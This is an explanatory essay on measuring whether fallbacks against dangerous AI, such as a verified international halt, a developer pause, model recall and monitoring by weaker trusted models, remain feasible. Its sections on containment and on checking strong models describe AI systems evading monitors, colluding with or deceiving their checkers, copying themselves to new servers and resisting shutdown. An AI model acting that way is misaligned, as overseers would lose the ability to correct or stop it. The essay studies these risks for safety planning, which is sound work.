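# Indicators for tracking whether AI safety fallbacks are still feasible

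## What is a fallback in AI safety, and how can it be lost while the main plan is still running?

An AI safety fallback is a backup plan that a government or developer keeps in case its main plan for handling advanced AI fails. Examples include an internationally verified halt to development and the recall of a dangerous model. A fallback depends on facts about chips, software, companies and laws, which change while the main plan goes ahead, some of them permanently. A government can therefore lose a fallback without deciding to give it up, and without noticing.

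Suppose a handful of companies train ever stronger AI models, test each one for danger and add safeguards as they learn. Governments let them continue, assuming they could order everyone to stop if the tests found something alarming. Training with tests and safeguards is the main plan, and the order to stop is the fallback. The order can work only if inspectors can find the large computing sites and nobody can build a dangerous model anywhere else. Both are conditions of the fallback. An indicator is a measurable quantity that shows how close a condition is to failing, such as the number of AI chips outside the sites that inspectors know about.

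*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) states the governments' assumption more precisely. The option to restrain AI survives if major governments could still impose sufficient restrictions once they came to believe that further development posed unacceptable risks. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that favours a global halt, but the definition leaves open whether anyone should ever use the option. An earlier MIRI paper, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), distinguishes the "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional machinery needed to halt on demand, from the "Halt", which is the use of that machinery.

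MIRI's *Summary* of that paper recommends building the off switch before there is agreement to use it, because construction could take years. If the governments in the example have built nothing, the conditions have to hold from the day they decide until construction is finished.

### Compute, weights and capability

The frontier means the most capable AI systems at a given date, or the developers that make them. A frontier model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it responds to an input. During training, the developer sets the weights by running huge amounts of data through the model and adjusting the numbers to improve its outputs. Inference means using the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task.

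Both activities use compute, the processing power of AI chips. Training compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Because chips differ in speed, the research organisation Epoch AI measures stocks of them in H100-equivalents (H100e), named after a widely used Nvidia processor. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* calculates this figure by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of an H100, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. The unit covers only peak arithmetic speed, so two stocks with the same H100e figure can differ in memory and in the connections between chips, both of which affect what their owner can train.

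The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported a world total of more than 15 million H100e, based on data that Epoch released in January 2026. A researcher at Epoch AI guessed that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million at the end of 2025. The figures for Google and Meta are harder to estimate, because their parent companies own roughly a third of the world's total and use much of it for other things. Even so, an order that applied only to the best-known developers would leave out a large number of chips.

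Lawmakers have used training compute to decide which models need special rules, because a developer can estimate it before the model exists, whereas capabilities show up only in testing. *Article 51* of the European Union's AI Act (European Commission) presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The article also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary as algorithms and hardware improve. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) noted in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the figure dated from 2023, that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has the 10^25 threshold.

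Developers that cross the European compute threshold take on extra duties. Under the halt that Barnett describes, states would instead prohibit training above a set amount of compute, move every cluster of chips above a certain size into monitored data centres, and verify one another's compliance.

Governments need to measure what AI models can do as well as the compute that goes into them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks, which are standard tests, into one score. According to Epoch AI, the scale is arbitrary, set so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150, and only differences between models are meaningful. By Epoch AI's count, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a seven-point gap is worth about six months of progress at that pace. Scores can shift slightly as new results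 come in, and the index will overstate a model's ability if its developer tuned it to do well on particular benchmarks.

Epoch sees some evidence that this tuning is more aggressive among open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access, which it can withdraw, but a developer can't withdraw access to weights it has made public.

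### Why training is easier to restrain than use

Barnett writes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If an H100 sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second during training, about 40 per cent of its rated 16-bit speed, a cluster of 10,000 would reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days. A single server with eight H100s would take 99 years, though one or two such servers may be enough to run the trained model.

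Inspectors looking for forbidden training can therefore concentrate on a limited number of very large sites. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), points out that forbidden use could happen at many more sites, which are smaller and harder to spot, because running a model takes far less compute than training one.

In the example, governments therefore have a deadline for ordering their halt, which is when someone first trains a dangerous model. If they order it before then, people can keep using existing models, and the order only has to cover the big clusters. If they order it later, someone has to monitor every cluster that could run the new model.

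Deleting the model would not settle the problem. Training leaves copies of the weights on many chips, along with saved checkpoints from earlier stages. The weights of a leading open model fit on an ordinary hard drive, at about one terabyte. Even if a developer deleted every copy, it could not prove this to a rival government. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

The deadline may also come earlier than the word "dangerous" suggests, because Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could do much of the work of building a harmful successor, or if somebody could modify it for either purpose. A model that speeds up AI research might look like a useful product to the company that trained it and the government supervising that company.

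Although a few chips can run a model in Barnett's comparison, running many thousands of copies at once takes a large cluster. Reasoning models gain ability by computing for longer on each problem, so if a dangerous capability appeared only after very long computation, monitors at large sites might still be able to detect it. If developers learn to spread one training run across many small clusters, training will also become hard to detect. Barnett presents the sharp division between training and inference as a feature of current methods, which future methods might blur.

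### Impossible, too expensive, or nobody to carry it out

Governments can lose the option to halt AI development in more than one way, and the remedies differ. A halt could become impossible to enforce, however hard governments try. For example, if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a dangerous model, inspectors could not enforce a limit on training compute.

Long before that, the halt may become so expensive or intrusive that governments will not choose it. If rival states stop trusting the devices that monitor each other's chips, they could demand to see every computation the chips run or, as a last resort, switch the chips off and let foreign inspectors confirm it. The halt would still work, but the economy would lose the use of existing AI as well as the promise of better models. Lowering the size limit on permitted clusters has a similar effect, because inspectors have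 to enter many more buildings.

Whether governments would find a halt too burdensome depends on how frightened they are. Barnett thinks world leaders are unlikely to accept intrusive verification today, but more likely to if they came to see it as the way to avoid a race to catastrophe. An indicator can show that a halt is becoming more burdensome, but not how much of a burden governments will accept.

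The halt also fails if nobody has the authority, staff or technical means to carry it out. Most of the evidence comes from a narrower case, the emergency shutdown of a system that is already running. Colgan and colleagues conclude that if American officials decided tomorrow that an AI system had escaped its operator and they had to cut its electricity to stop it, neither federal nor state authorities could do so both quickly and legally.

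California's government published recommendations in November 2026 that would let officials order a model stopped at once, but they are not binding and the state currently has no such authority, as UA.News reported in *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Bills in Congress also include mechanisms to suspend or shut down dangerous systems, but they had not become law when Tam surveyed them in late 2026 in *United States*, a lawyer's review of frontier AI rules.

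Emil Michael, vice chair of a White House task force on advanced AI, is more confident. He claims that the executive already has a wide range of tools for dealing with AI companies, according to a Cato Institute commentary, *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* The same commentary finds it unclear which agency is responsible for judging whether companies keep their safety commitments. Michael may be right about the tools, but the governments in the example would still have a problem, because leverage over a company is different from the practical ability to stop a system.

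The practical ability to carry out a shutdown depends on fairly mundane knowledge. According to *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), written with colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, before ordering a shutdown an official must establish where the incident originates, which intervention would end it with the least disruption, and who controls the means of intervening and how to contact them. The sites covered by an order to halt training would be easier to find because they are bigger, but the order would still require an official with the power to issue it and people who could check that the chips had stopped.

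It is a stretch to say that the United States lost an option, since the legal mechanisms for it never existed. But a working arrangement can also disappear. A war between the United States and China would cut off the diplomatic contact that a joint halt depends on, and Barnett expects that rebuilding it during the war would be extraordinarily difficult.

How far a government can recover depends on what it has lost. Barnett classes weak enforcement and a state's refusal to allow inspections as reversible, and a legislature can create a missing power if it has the votes. Chips scattered beyond inspectors' reach are hard to bring back. Barnett considers it almost impossible to reverse the development or release of a dangerous model, or the discovery of cheaper ways to train one.

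### Gradual and sudden losses

A fallback can be lost gradually as training comes to need less compute. As researchers find more efficient methods, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, according to the estimates Barnett collects. If a dangerous model needs 10,000 chips today and inspectors don't monitor clusters of 100 chips or fewer, a hundredfold fall would allow the model to be trained in an unmonitored cluster in the same amount of time. That would take a little over four years at the slowest rate and between thirteen and fourteen months at the fastest. At either rate, governments could track the trend and respond by lowering the permitted cluster size, though enforcement would become more intrusive each time.

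Publishing a model's weights removes a fallback suddenly. The day before a developer posts a dangerous model online, the authorities may be able to deal with one company and its data centres. Soon after, thousands of people may have copies. A count of the copies in circulation would stay at zero until it was too late to be useful, so an observer has to measure something earlier, such as how many months open-weight models usually trail closed ones. That lag gives a rough idea of when a release might come, though the weights could be stolen sooner.

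Barnett doubts that measurement can give enough warning even of gradual losses. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or can tell before a model is trained what it will be able to do. *The Closing Window* concludes that there are no reliable indicators before a point of no return, and advises governments to act now instead of waiting for clearer signals.

This is a serious objection to any set of indicators, and nobody can name the exact point, but governments may not need to. In the example above, a government that needed six months to put a halt into effect would have time to spare under both estimates. One that needed two years would still have time under the slow estimate but would already be too late under the fast one, so it would have good reason to start at once.

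Acting early also has drawbacks. Barnett says preserving the option would cost relatively little, which may be true for tracking chips. The Cato commentary warns against giving government wide and largely unchecked power over AI companies, a fair worry about emergency powers that might be in law for years before anyone needed them. Measurement would help show which preparations are urgent and which can wait, but it has to reveal a loss early enough for somebody to respond. Checking this means comparing the time left before a condition fails (closure time) with the time needed to learn of the change, decide and act (required notice).

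## What does each fallback need in order to work?

A worldwide halt depends on where the world's AI chips are, while a recall depends on where the copies of one model are. One can become infeasible while the other remains feasible, so a government has to compare closure time with required notice separately for each condition of each fallback.

### An internationally verified halt

The halt in Barnett's paper follows a draft treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote at MIRI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. Member states would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs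 would need no permission. The ceiling for further training of existing models would be 10^23 FLOP. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and nobody could stop people from using the ones whose weights were public.

States would also have 120 days to find every cluster of chips larger than 16 H100e, register it and move it into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own that many. The largest cluster exempt from registration would be impractical for a forbidden training run. At half their rated 8-bit speed, sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

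Smaller clusters are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect it to become quite difficult below 100, so they admit that their own limit of 16 is hard to enforce. They also stress that the danger depends on the absolute number of chips inspectors miss. If the world's stock grew tenfold and inspectors still missed one per cent, the missing chips could do ten times as much training.

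Training a dangerous model must also continue to require a lot of compute. If training methods became three times more efficient each year, then after two years sixteen chips could do in 81 days what had once taken them two years. The draft would therefore restrict research into more efficient methods. It also assumes that nobody has trained a dangerous model yet, since its main limits apply to training, not use.

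Both the United States and China would have to consent, because each could veto decisions under the treaty. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would give about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without enforcement elsewhere might give a couple of years. MIRI argues that the halt could work even if some countries refused to join, as long as the coalition controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing.

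Some of the equipment needed for a halt is also missing. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, found no technical obstacle to tracking chip shipments or inspecting data centres, but they put chips that report their own location in the lowest category of readiness. A year later Barnett wrote that chip monitoring still had to advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations before it could withstand attacks by states. Until then, a halt would rely heavily on in-person inspections.

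### A pause by developers

Developers could pause sooner than governments because they don't need a treaty. All the leading developers would have to take part and be able to check on each other, and everyone else would have to be too far behind to catch up before the pause ended.

Developers who want to pause together need some assurance that it is legal. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down, and within nine hours the four biggest developers had endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Six days later, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down by itself, but argue that antitrust law forbids rivals to agree on it (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*, 2026).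 Amodei had foreseen this problem and asked the government to mediate, or at least enable, talks between the companies.

They also need reasons to keep to it. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and President Trump's opposition among the obstacles. The companies have since agreed with the White House on dates for hiring auditors and setting up internal controls, but Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* mentions no pause among the commitments.

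Rivals may still be able to keep to a pause, however. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, imagines two countries that could each build superintelligence. The risk of extinction is 50 per cent if your country builds it first, 60 per cent if your rival does, and 10 per cent if both go slowly. If you expect your rival to rush, rushing yourself looks safer, but if you expect it to wait, rushing raises the risk from 10 to 50 per cent. An agreement to pause can therefore hold if both sides see the danger and believe that the other will wait. Carlsmith warns that it breaks down if either side thinks the danger is imaginary.

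A developer that is ahead can slow down without anyone's agreement and spend the time on safety while its rivals catch up. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead". The developer gains only as much time as its lead, and less if a rival steals its model weights or methods. It also has to know roughly how far ahead it is.

Anthropic has delayed the first and most expensive stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). It moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to work such as safety and monitoring, while smaller experiments continued. A developer with a six-month lead could delay four times by six weeks and still be ahead. One level with its rivals would fall behind during the first delay, and the rivals would still pose whatever danger it had hoped to avoid.

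### Recalling or containing a dangerous model

A developer can withdraw a closed model by cutting off access if it holds the only copies of the weights. If it has shared the weights with a few partners, Barnett thinks the authorities might stop them from spreading further, but would find it extremely difficult to verify that nobody had made another copy. The developer may also be a suspect, because it could extract weights from secure hardware much more easily than an outsider could.

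Once copies of a model are out, the remaining option is containment, which means preventing people from running them. Monitors would have to cover every cluster that could run the model. If the model fits on one or two servers, that would include clusters well below the treaty's limit of 16 H100e.

Containment also requires that the model cannot spread by itself. Barnett considers future systems that might acquire computing power, copy themselves to new servers and adapt to attempts to shut them down. He cites a RAND report on extreme countermeasures, including high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and attempting to shut down the internet, and adds that even these might fail because some data centres have shielding. Models that run only on particular hardware would be easier to contain, but Barnett and colleagues rated that technology far from ready.

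### Checking strong models with weaker ones

A developer that does not trust its strongest model may still be able to use it under supervision. A weaker model that the developer has good reason to trust checks the stronger model's proposed actions and refers anything suspicious to a person. This works only if the weaker model can recognise harmful work. If the stronger model writes code that the weaker one cannot follow, the check will catch only clumsy attempts to cause harm.

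The developer trusted the old checker partly because it was weak, so replacing it with a more capable model may not help. A stronger checker might itself deceive people or cooperate with the model it is supposed to check. The capability gap between the two models therefore has to stay small while the checker remains weak enough, or well enough understood, to trust. People also need time to review what the checker flags and the authority to stop the stronger model.

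Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify much confidence in getting useful safety research from models that might be working against their developers. Carlsmith is more hopeful and thinks automated safety research would be the best use of a pause. If he is right, a pause of a few years could achieve a lot, but only if developers could check the AI systems doing the research.

### Time for defenders

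Sometimes a developer discovers a dangerous capability before anyone else has it, which gives people time to prepare. In late November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers were alarmed enough to form an emergency review group, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The group could start work before the models went on sale.

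The developer has to notice the capability and warn the right people. Defenders then have to act before someone else trains a similar model or releases one that anyone can download. They also need a defence that works: a lag of six months could be ample for fixing one program but would not help against a weapon with no known defence. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic because biological weapons, for example, appear much easier to build than to defend against. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers may get the new tools before every hospital and power company has repaired its software.

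Some of the conditions for the six fallbacks have a matching indicator among the five, while others need a separate judgement.

| Fallback | Condition | Indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Verified halt | Hidden chips cannot train a dangerous model | Share of compute that could be monitored, with the unmonitored residual |
| Verified halt | Dangerous models still take large clusters to train | Cost of reaching a given capability |
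| Verified halt | No dangerous model is already in circulation | Spread of model weights |
| Verified halt | The United States and China both consent | None of the five |
| Developers' pause | The leading developers are few enough for all to join | Number of developers at the frontier |
| Developers' pause | Others cannot catch up before it ends | Cost of reaching a given capability |
| Developers' pause | The law allows the agreement | None of the five |
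| Using up a lead | The leader is far enough ahead | Number of developers at the frontier, with the size of the lead |
| Recall or containment | For recall, only the developer holds the weights | Spread of model weights |
| Recall or containment | For containment, monitors can reach every cluster able to run the model | Share of compute that could be monitored |
| Checking by trusted models | The trusted model can recognise harmful work | Gap between trusted and untrusted models |
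| Time for defenders | The capability spreads more slowly than defenders prepare | Spread of model weights (open-weight lag) and cost of reaching a given capability |
| Time for defenders | A workable defence exists | None of the five |

### How one loss leads to another

Barnett identifies fifteen ways governments could lose the option of restraint. He sorts them into four groups and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

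| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Subversion of chip monitoring |
| Training limits | Continued algorithmic progress; new methods, including longer computation per question | Training spread across many small clusters; failure of research restrictions | |
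| Dangerous models | Development; release; release of models that can run without people | | |
| Politics | | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | Influence of AI companies; refusal of inspections; weak deterrence and enforcement |

The ratings are one researcher's judgements and don't include probabilities. They are most useful alongside his account of which pathways cause or worsen others. Eight of the fifteen pathways could lead directly to the development of a dangerous model. Others work through politics. As society comes to depend on AI, AI companies gain influence, which makes states more likely to refuse inspections.

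A reversible loss can also cause a permanent one. In Barnett's account, if a state refused inspections, research restrictions could fail, and researchers might then discover cheaper ways to train a dangerous model. If the state let the inspectors back in a few years later, their job would be harder, because nobody can undo the discovery.

### Why the first failure counts

A limit on training works, according to Barnett, only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and if models below the limit are harmless. Success on one condition cannot make up for failure on the other. When every condition is necessary, the fallback closes as soon as the first one fails:

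closure time of the fallback = the shortest closure time among its conditions

Suppose a halt has three necessary conditions, which analysts expect to fail in 60, 48 and 12 months. The halt would stop being feasible when the first one fails, in 12 months, so a government that needs 24 months' notice is already a year late. If it looked only at the average, 40 months, it might conclude that it had 16 months to spare. Any index that averages the indicators can lead to this mistake.

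Applying the rule takes care when one method can replace another. If inspectors can find chips through either sales records or site visits, they lose track of the chips only when both methods fail. Barnett and colleagues allow for this by marking each measure as required, possibly required or merely helpful for a given plan.

Two trends can also reduce the same margin. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 100 times as much compute as the largest hidden stock of chips could supply. If the requirement falls threefold each year and the stock stays constant, the margin lasts 4.2 years. If the stock doubles each year and the requirement stays constant, it lasts 6.6 years. If both happen, it lasts 2.6 years. An analyst who studied the trends separately and took the shorter estimate would overestimate the time left by more than a year and a half.

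### Is feasibility a matter of cost?

Few of these conditions fail outright. Inspectors with enough money and willingness to intrude could look for clusters of 100 chips, or even eight, so it may seem wrong to call a fallback either feasible or infeasible.

A government can address the objection by stating, before it takes a reading, how much it is willing to do to enforce a halt. If it will search for clusters of 1,000 chips but nothing smaller, a halt stops being feasible once fewer than 1,000 chips are enough to train a dangerous model in a practical time. If it will search for clusters as small as 16 chips, a halt stays feasible for longer. The government's choice changes the value at which the condition fails, but not the indicator itself.

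Burdens also accumulate, and the first-failure rule can miss this. A legislature might accept inspections, limits on research or more expensive cloud computing separately but reject all three together, even though no single condition had failed. Someone therefore has to add up the burdens as well as look for the shortest closure time.

The government must also say how long it needs the fallback to last, because a three-year halt could be feasible when a thirty-year halt is not. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could continue for decades. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing potentially world-ending AI for at least a few years, but he is much less sure about decades, because research on algorithms is easier to hide than a data centre. He uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. At that rate,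 a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Research would probably slow during a pause, though AI systems that do research could speed it up again.

### Are the fallbacks worth having?

Carlsmith supports "building the brakes", meaning gaining the ability to restrain AI in case stronger evidence shows that safety requires it. Barnett and Scher say it should be uncontroversial for humanity to be able to stop AI development if it decides to. Having this ability is easier to defend than using it, although officials could misuse the powers involved even if nobody ever ordered a halt.

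Carlsmith worries most that restraint could concentrate power. To be confident that nobody anywhere was doing forbidden research, governments would need surveillance he considers much scarier than chip tracking. Democracies might also lose ground to authoritarian rivals. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty creates some openings for authoritarian abuse and gives up America's technological lead. They reply that without the treaty, between one and ten people would probably control superintelligence. This is a strong reply for readers who expect superintelligence soon, but those who think it is distant have less reason to accept the surveillance now.

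If safe advanced AI would save lives, delaying it also means more deaths. In a 2026 analysis that Carlsmith discusses, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers only people alive today. He concludes that they would generally gain from a slowdown of at most a few years, once developers had the most advanced systems they could make safe. Carlsmith gives more weight to future generations. As rough figures, he uses a death rate of about 0.75 per cent a year and a yearly risk of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI of 0.1 per cent. Even if safe superintelligence removed both risks, another year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks safety research could easily achieve that for years, though maybe not for decades. By the same test, governments should end a halt if research has stopped making AI safer.

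Others object to much milder measures. In November Amodei proposed that Congress consider mandatory audits and a 60-to-90-day wait before a new model could help develop its successor. Axios reported that David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture" because big developers can absorb the fixed costs. The treaty would affect many more organisations. MIRI compares a cluster of 16 H100e to one at a well-funded university laboratory.

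The fallbacks can also conflict. A country that races to gain a lead it can use up later gives its rivals a reason to race, which makes a joint halt harder to arrange. If the number of frontier developers fell from six to two, a pause would be easier to negotiate, but two companies would hold the power that six had shared.

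## What makes a measurement a useful warning that an option is closing?

To judge whether there is enough time to respond before an option closes, an analyst needs to know the indicator's current value, how fast it is changing, the value at which the option closes, and how long a response would take.

### Calculating the time left

Call the present value x and the failure value x*. If the indicator falls by a factor of r each year, so that r = 2 means it halves, then:

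closure time in years = ln(x / x*) / ln(r)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the result is the number of years the quantity takes to fall from x to x*. For a quantity that rises by a factor of r each year, such as a growing stock of hidden chips, the ratio is x* / x instead. The warning is useful only if closure time is longer than required notice, which is the reporting delay plus the time needed to decide and put the fallback into effect.

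Suppose the leading developers could pause safely only while it would cost an outsider at least $100 million to catch up, because hundreds of companies could afford anything less. If the cost is $800 million today and halves every year, it will reach $100 million in three years. Cost estimates come out six months late, the developers would need six months to agree terms, and they would need another year to set up ways of checking on each other. These delays add up to two years, which leaves one year to spare.

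The reporting delay matters because the estimate is out of date when it arrives. By the time the developers read that catching up costs $800 million, the true cost is about $570 million.

If the cost fell to a third each year instead of half, closure time would be just under 23 months and the developers would already be more than a month late. An analyst who knows today's cost exactly can therefore still misjudge the time left by more than a year. If the developers also want the pause to hold for twelve months, the spare year disappears even if the cost only halves each year.

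The formula assumes a steady rate of change, so it cannot predict a sudden event such as the theft of a model's weights.

### Signposts and the five tests

Military planners worked on a similar problem as the Cold War ended. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a method that the research institute RAND developed for the US Army. Planners list the assumptions whose failure would significantly change an existing plan, then look for "signposts", which are events or thresholds that clearly indicate an assumption is becoming more or less secure. In a later book with the same title, Dewar gives the example of a dinner planned for a restaurant patio. The plan assumes good weather, and a morning forecast of rain is a signpost that leaves time to move the table indoors.

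The RAND method includes a version of the required-notice comparison. Planners ask whether they would get warning that an assumption was failing, and whether the warning would leave enough time for the response. If so, they can wait, but if the warning would come too late, they should consider acting now. When they expect no warning, they can still wait if a response would work quickly after the failure, but this isn't possible when the failure is the public release of a dangerous model.

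Planners at an Army workshop found technological signposts easier to define than political ones. To check whether American long-range weapons would remain effective, they could watch for demonstrations of countermeasures and estimate how long an enemy would take to field them. But despite a concerted effort, they could not find a single incident that would show whether the United Nations was replacing the United States as the world's policeman. One peacekeeping mission would not settle it, and neither would three out of four. It is similarly hard to name an incident that would show whether the United States and China would both consent to a halt.

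Some political signposts give useful warning. Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar platform in the Troll gas field, which would be profitable only if gas prices stayed high. Prices depended partly on an informal agreement among European countries to buy no more than 35 per cent of their gas and oil from the Soviet Union. Shell's planners worked out what kind of Soviet reform might end that limit and who might lead it, and Mikhail Gorbachev was on their list. They could observe his rise years before cheap Soviet gas reached the market.

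The formula and RAND's experience suggest five tests for any proposed signal:

1. It tracks a condition that the fallback cannot do without.
2. Somebody has stated beforehand the value at which that condition fails.
3. Somebody who is able to act can observe it.
4. It arrives in time, meaning that closure time is longer than required notice.
5. People with an interest in the result would find it hard to manipulate.

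An indicator that fails the first test may give an accurate date for something that does not matter. Without a failure value, nobody can calculate a date. The third and fifth tests come more directly from Dewar and colleagues. They advise planners to settle who will monitor each signpost, since the right observer may work in another organisation. They also prefer signposts that are hard to fake, and give a bank robber's unloaded gun as an example of a misleading one.

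### Dating a decision backwards from the sea level

London's flood defences show the method working over a much longer period. The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river in east London, closes to keep out storm tides. Flood walls protect the areas downstream of it and hold back ordinary high tides upstream. The Environment Agency, which is in charge of the defences, has planned their future since 2012 under a programme called Thames Estuary 2100.

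*An adaptation pathway in action* (London Climate Change Partnership, 2021) sets out three explicit failure values for the plan. Two use the water level with a 0.1 per cent chance of occurring in any year. The Agency must raise the downstream walls before that level exceeds 5.24 metres at Southend-on-Sea, and upgrade or replace the barrier before the level there exceeds 6.5 metres. The third is an average of 50 barrier closures a year. More closures would leave too little time for maintenance, so the upstream walls must be higher by then so that the barrier can stay open for more tides.

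The Environment Agency works backwards from these values. According to its *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, the present barrier will probably stop giving the required protection in 2070. A replacement would take many years to design and build, so the Agency intends to choose between seven options by 2040, which means it needs about thirty years' notice. It also wants to secure land by 2050. Keeping every option open until it chooses requires rights to the land for each one.

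When projections change, the Environment Agency moves the deadlines but keeps the required heights. The original plan set a 2065 deadline for first raising the upstream walls. *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), the Agency's review of ten years of monitoring, found that the work might have to happen earlier because the Agency had adopted a higher projection of sea-level rise and a higher starting level for ordinary high tides. The deadline is now 2050, so the apparent margin shrank by 15 years even though the failure value did not change. Downstream, better measurement had lowered the estimated starting level for storm tides, which suggested that the first deadline there might be later.

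The review also shows that a sensible indicator can be too noisy to use alone. In the roughly 38 years after the barrier opened in 1982, it closed more than ten times in only three years, but one of those was 2013–14, when it closed 50 times. Anyone using a single year's count as the trigger would have concluded that the limit had been reached decades early. The counts show no statistically significant increase so far, so the Agency predicts future closures from the average height of spring tides instead.

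A long record can also mislead if the rate of change has increased. Sea level at Southend rose by about 1.4 millimetres a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 millimetres a year after 1990. An engineer who used the long-term average would have expected the sea to take more than twice as long to reach a given height as one who used the rate after 1990.

The third test is harder to pass than it looks, because whoever takes the measurement may lack the power to act on it. The Agency inspects more than 3,000 fixed defences but is responsible for maintaining only 12 per cent of them, or 39 per cent by length. In London, an act of 1879 lets it repair a neglected wall and charge the owner. Elsewhere it has no express power to make owners do the work.

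The Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* schedules indicator reviews every five years and plan updates every ten. That is frequent enough when a decision takes thirty years to carry out. But a quantity that halved every year would fall to 1/32 of its value between reviews.

### How quickly must inspectors notice missing uranium?

Nuclear inspectors work to much shorter deadlines. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, and it sets goals for how soon it should detect a diversion. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites the principle behind these goals, which is that detection time should roughly match conversion time, the time a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts.

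The IAEA estimates conversion time by assuming the worst about whatever its inspectors cannot see. It assumes that the state already has every secret facility it needs, has tested its processes with substitute materials, and has finished and tested the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. The agency may accept a longer detection time in a country where it has concluded that no undeclared nuclear material or activity exists. Inspectors of AI chips could likewise assume that any chips they had lost track of were already working together in one place.

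Detection time includes the reporting delay, but not the time governments need to decide on a response and carry it out. It therefore has to be shorter than conversion time. If conversion takes three weeks and inspectors discover the loss after three weeks, governments hear about it just as the state finishes the parts.

"Breakout time" applies the same idea to a country that can enrich its own uranium. It is the time the country would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb after deciding to build it. More centrifuges or a larger stock of partly enriched uranium shorten it. Analysts can therefore estimate it without knowing whether the country intends to build a bomb.

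In Iran's case, the United States and Israel agreed on much of the evidence but disagreed about which change should prompt action. *Restraining an Ally* (2018), which draws on interviews with former officials of both countries, explains that Israel's threshold was Iran's ability to break out quickly from sites that Israel could no longer destroy, while President Obama's was the breakout itself. Obama expected the United States to learn of any attempt long before it succeeded. *Washington and Israel on Iran* (Herzog, 2012) says Israel feared that Iran would use the wait to shorten the time a breakout would take, and that nobody might detect the breakout early enough.

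### The "zone of immunity"

In November 2011 Israel's defence minister, Ehud Barak, told CNN that within "probably three quarters" of a year nobody would be able to do anything practical about Iran's nuclear programme, because Iran was spreading it over more sites and entering a "zone of immunity". Makovsky (2011), in *Israel's Closing Window to Strike Iran*, writes that no Israeli official had previously made clear that technical capacity might limit the time for a strike. When asked for a date, Barak would say only that it was a matter of two or three quarters, not two or three years.

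The claim had a physical basis. Iran was bringing into operation an enrichment plant at Fordow, under a mountain near Qom, which appeared to be beyond the reach of Israeli airstrikes. But in his later account in Tablet, Barak defines the zone as the point at which a strike would cause too little damage and delay to be worth its military, political and diplomatic risks. Two people with the same intelligence could put that point in different years, depending on how much risk they would accept.

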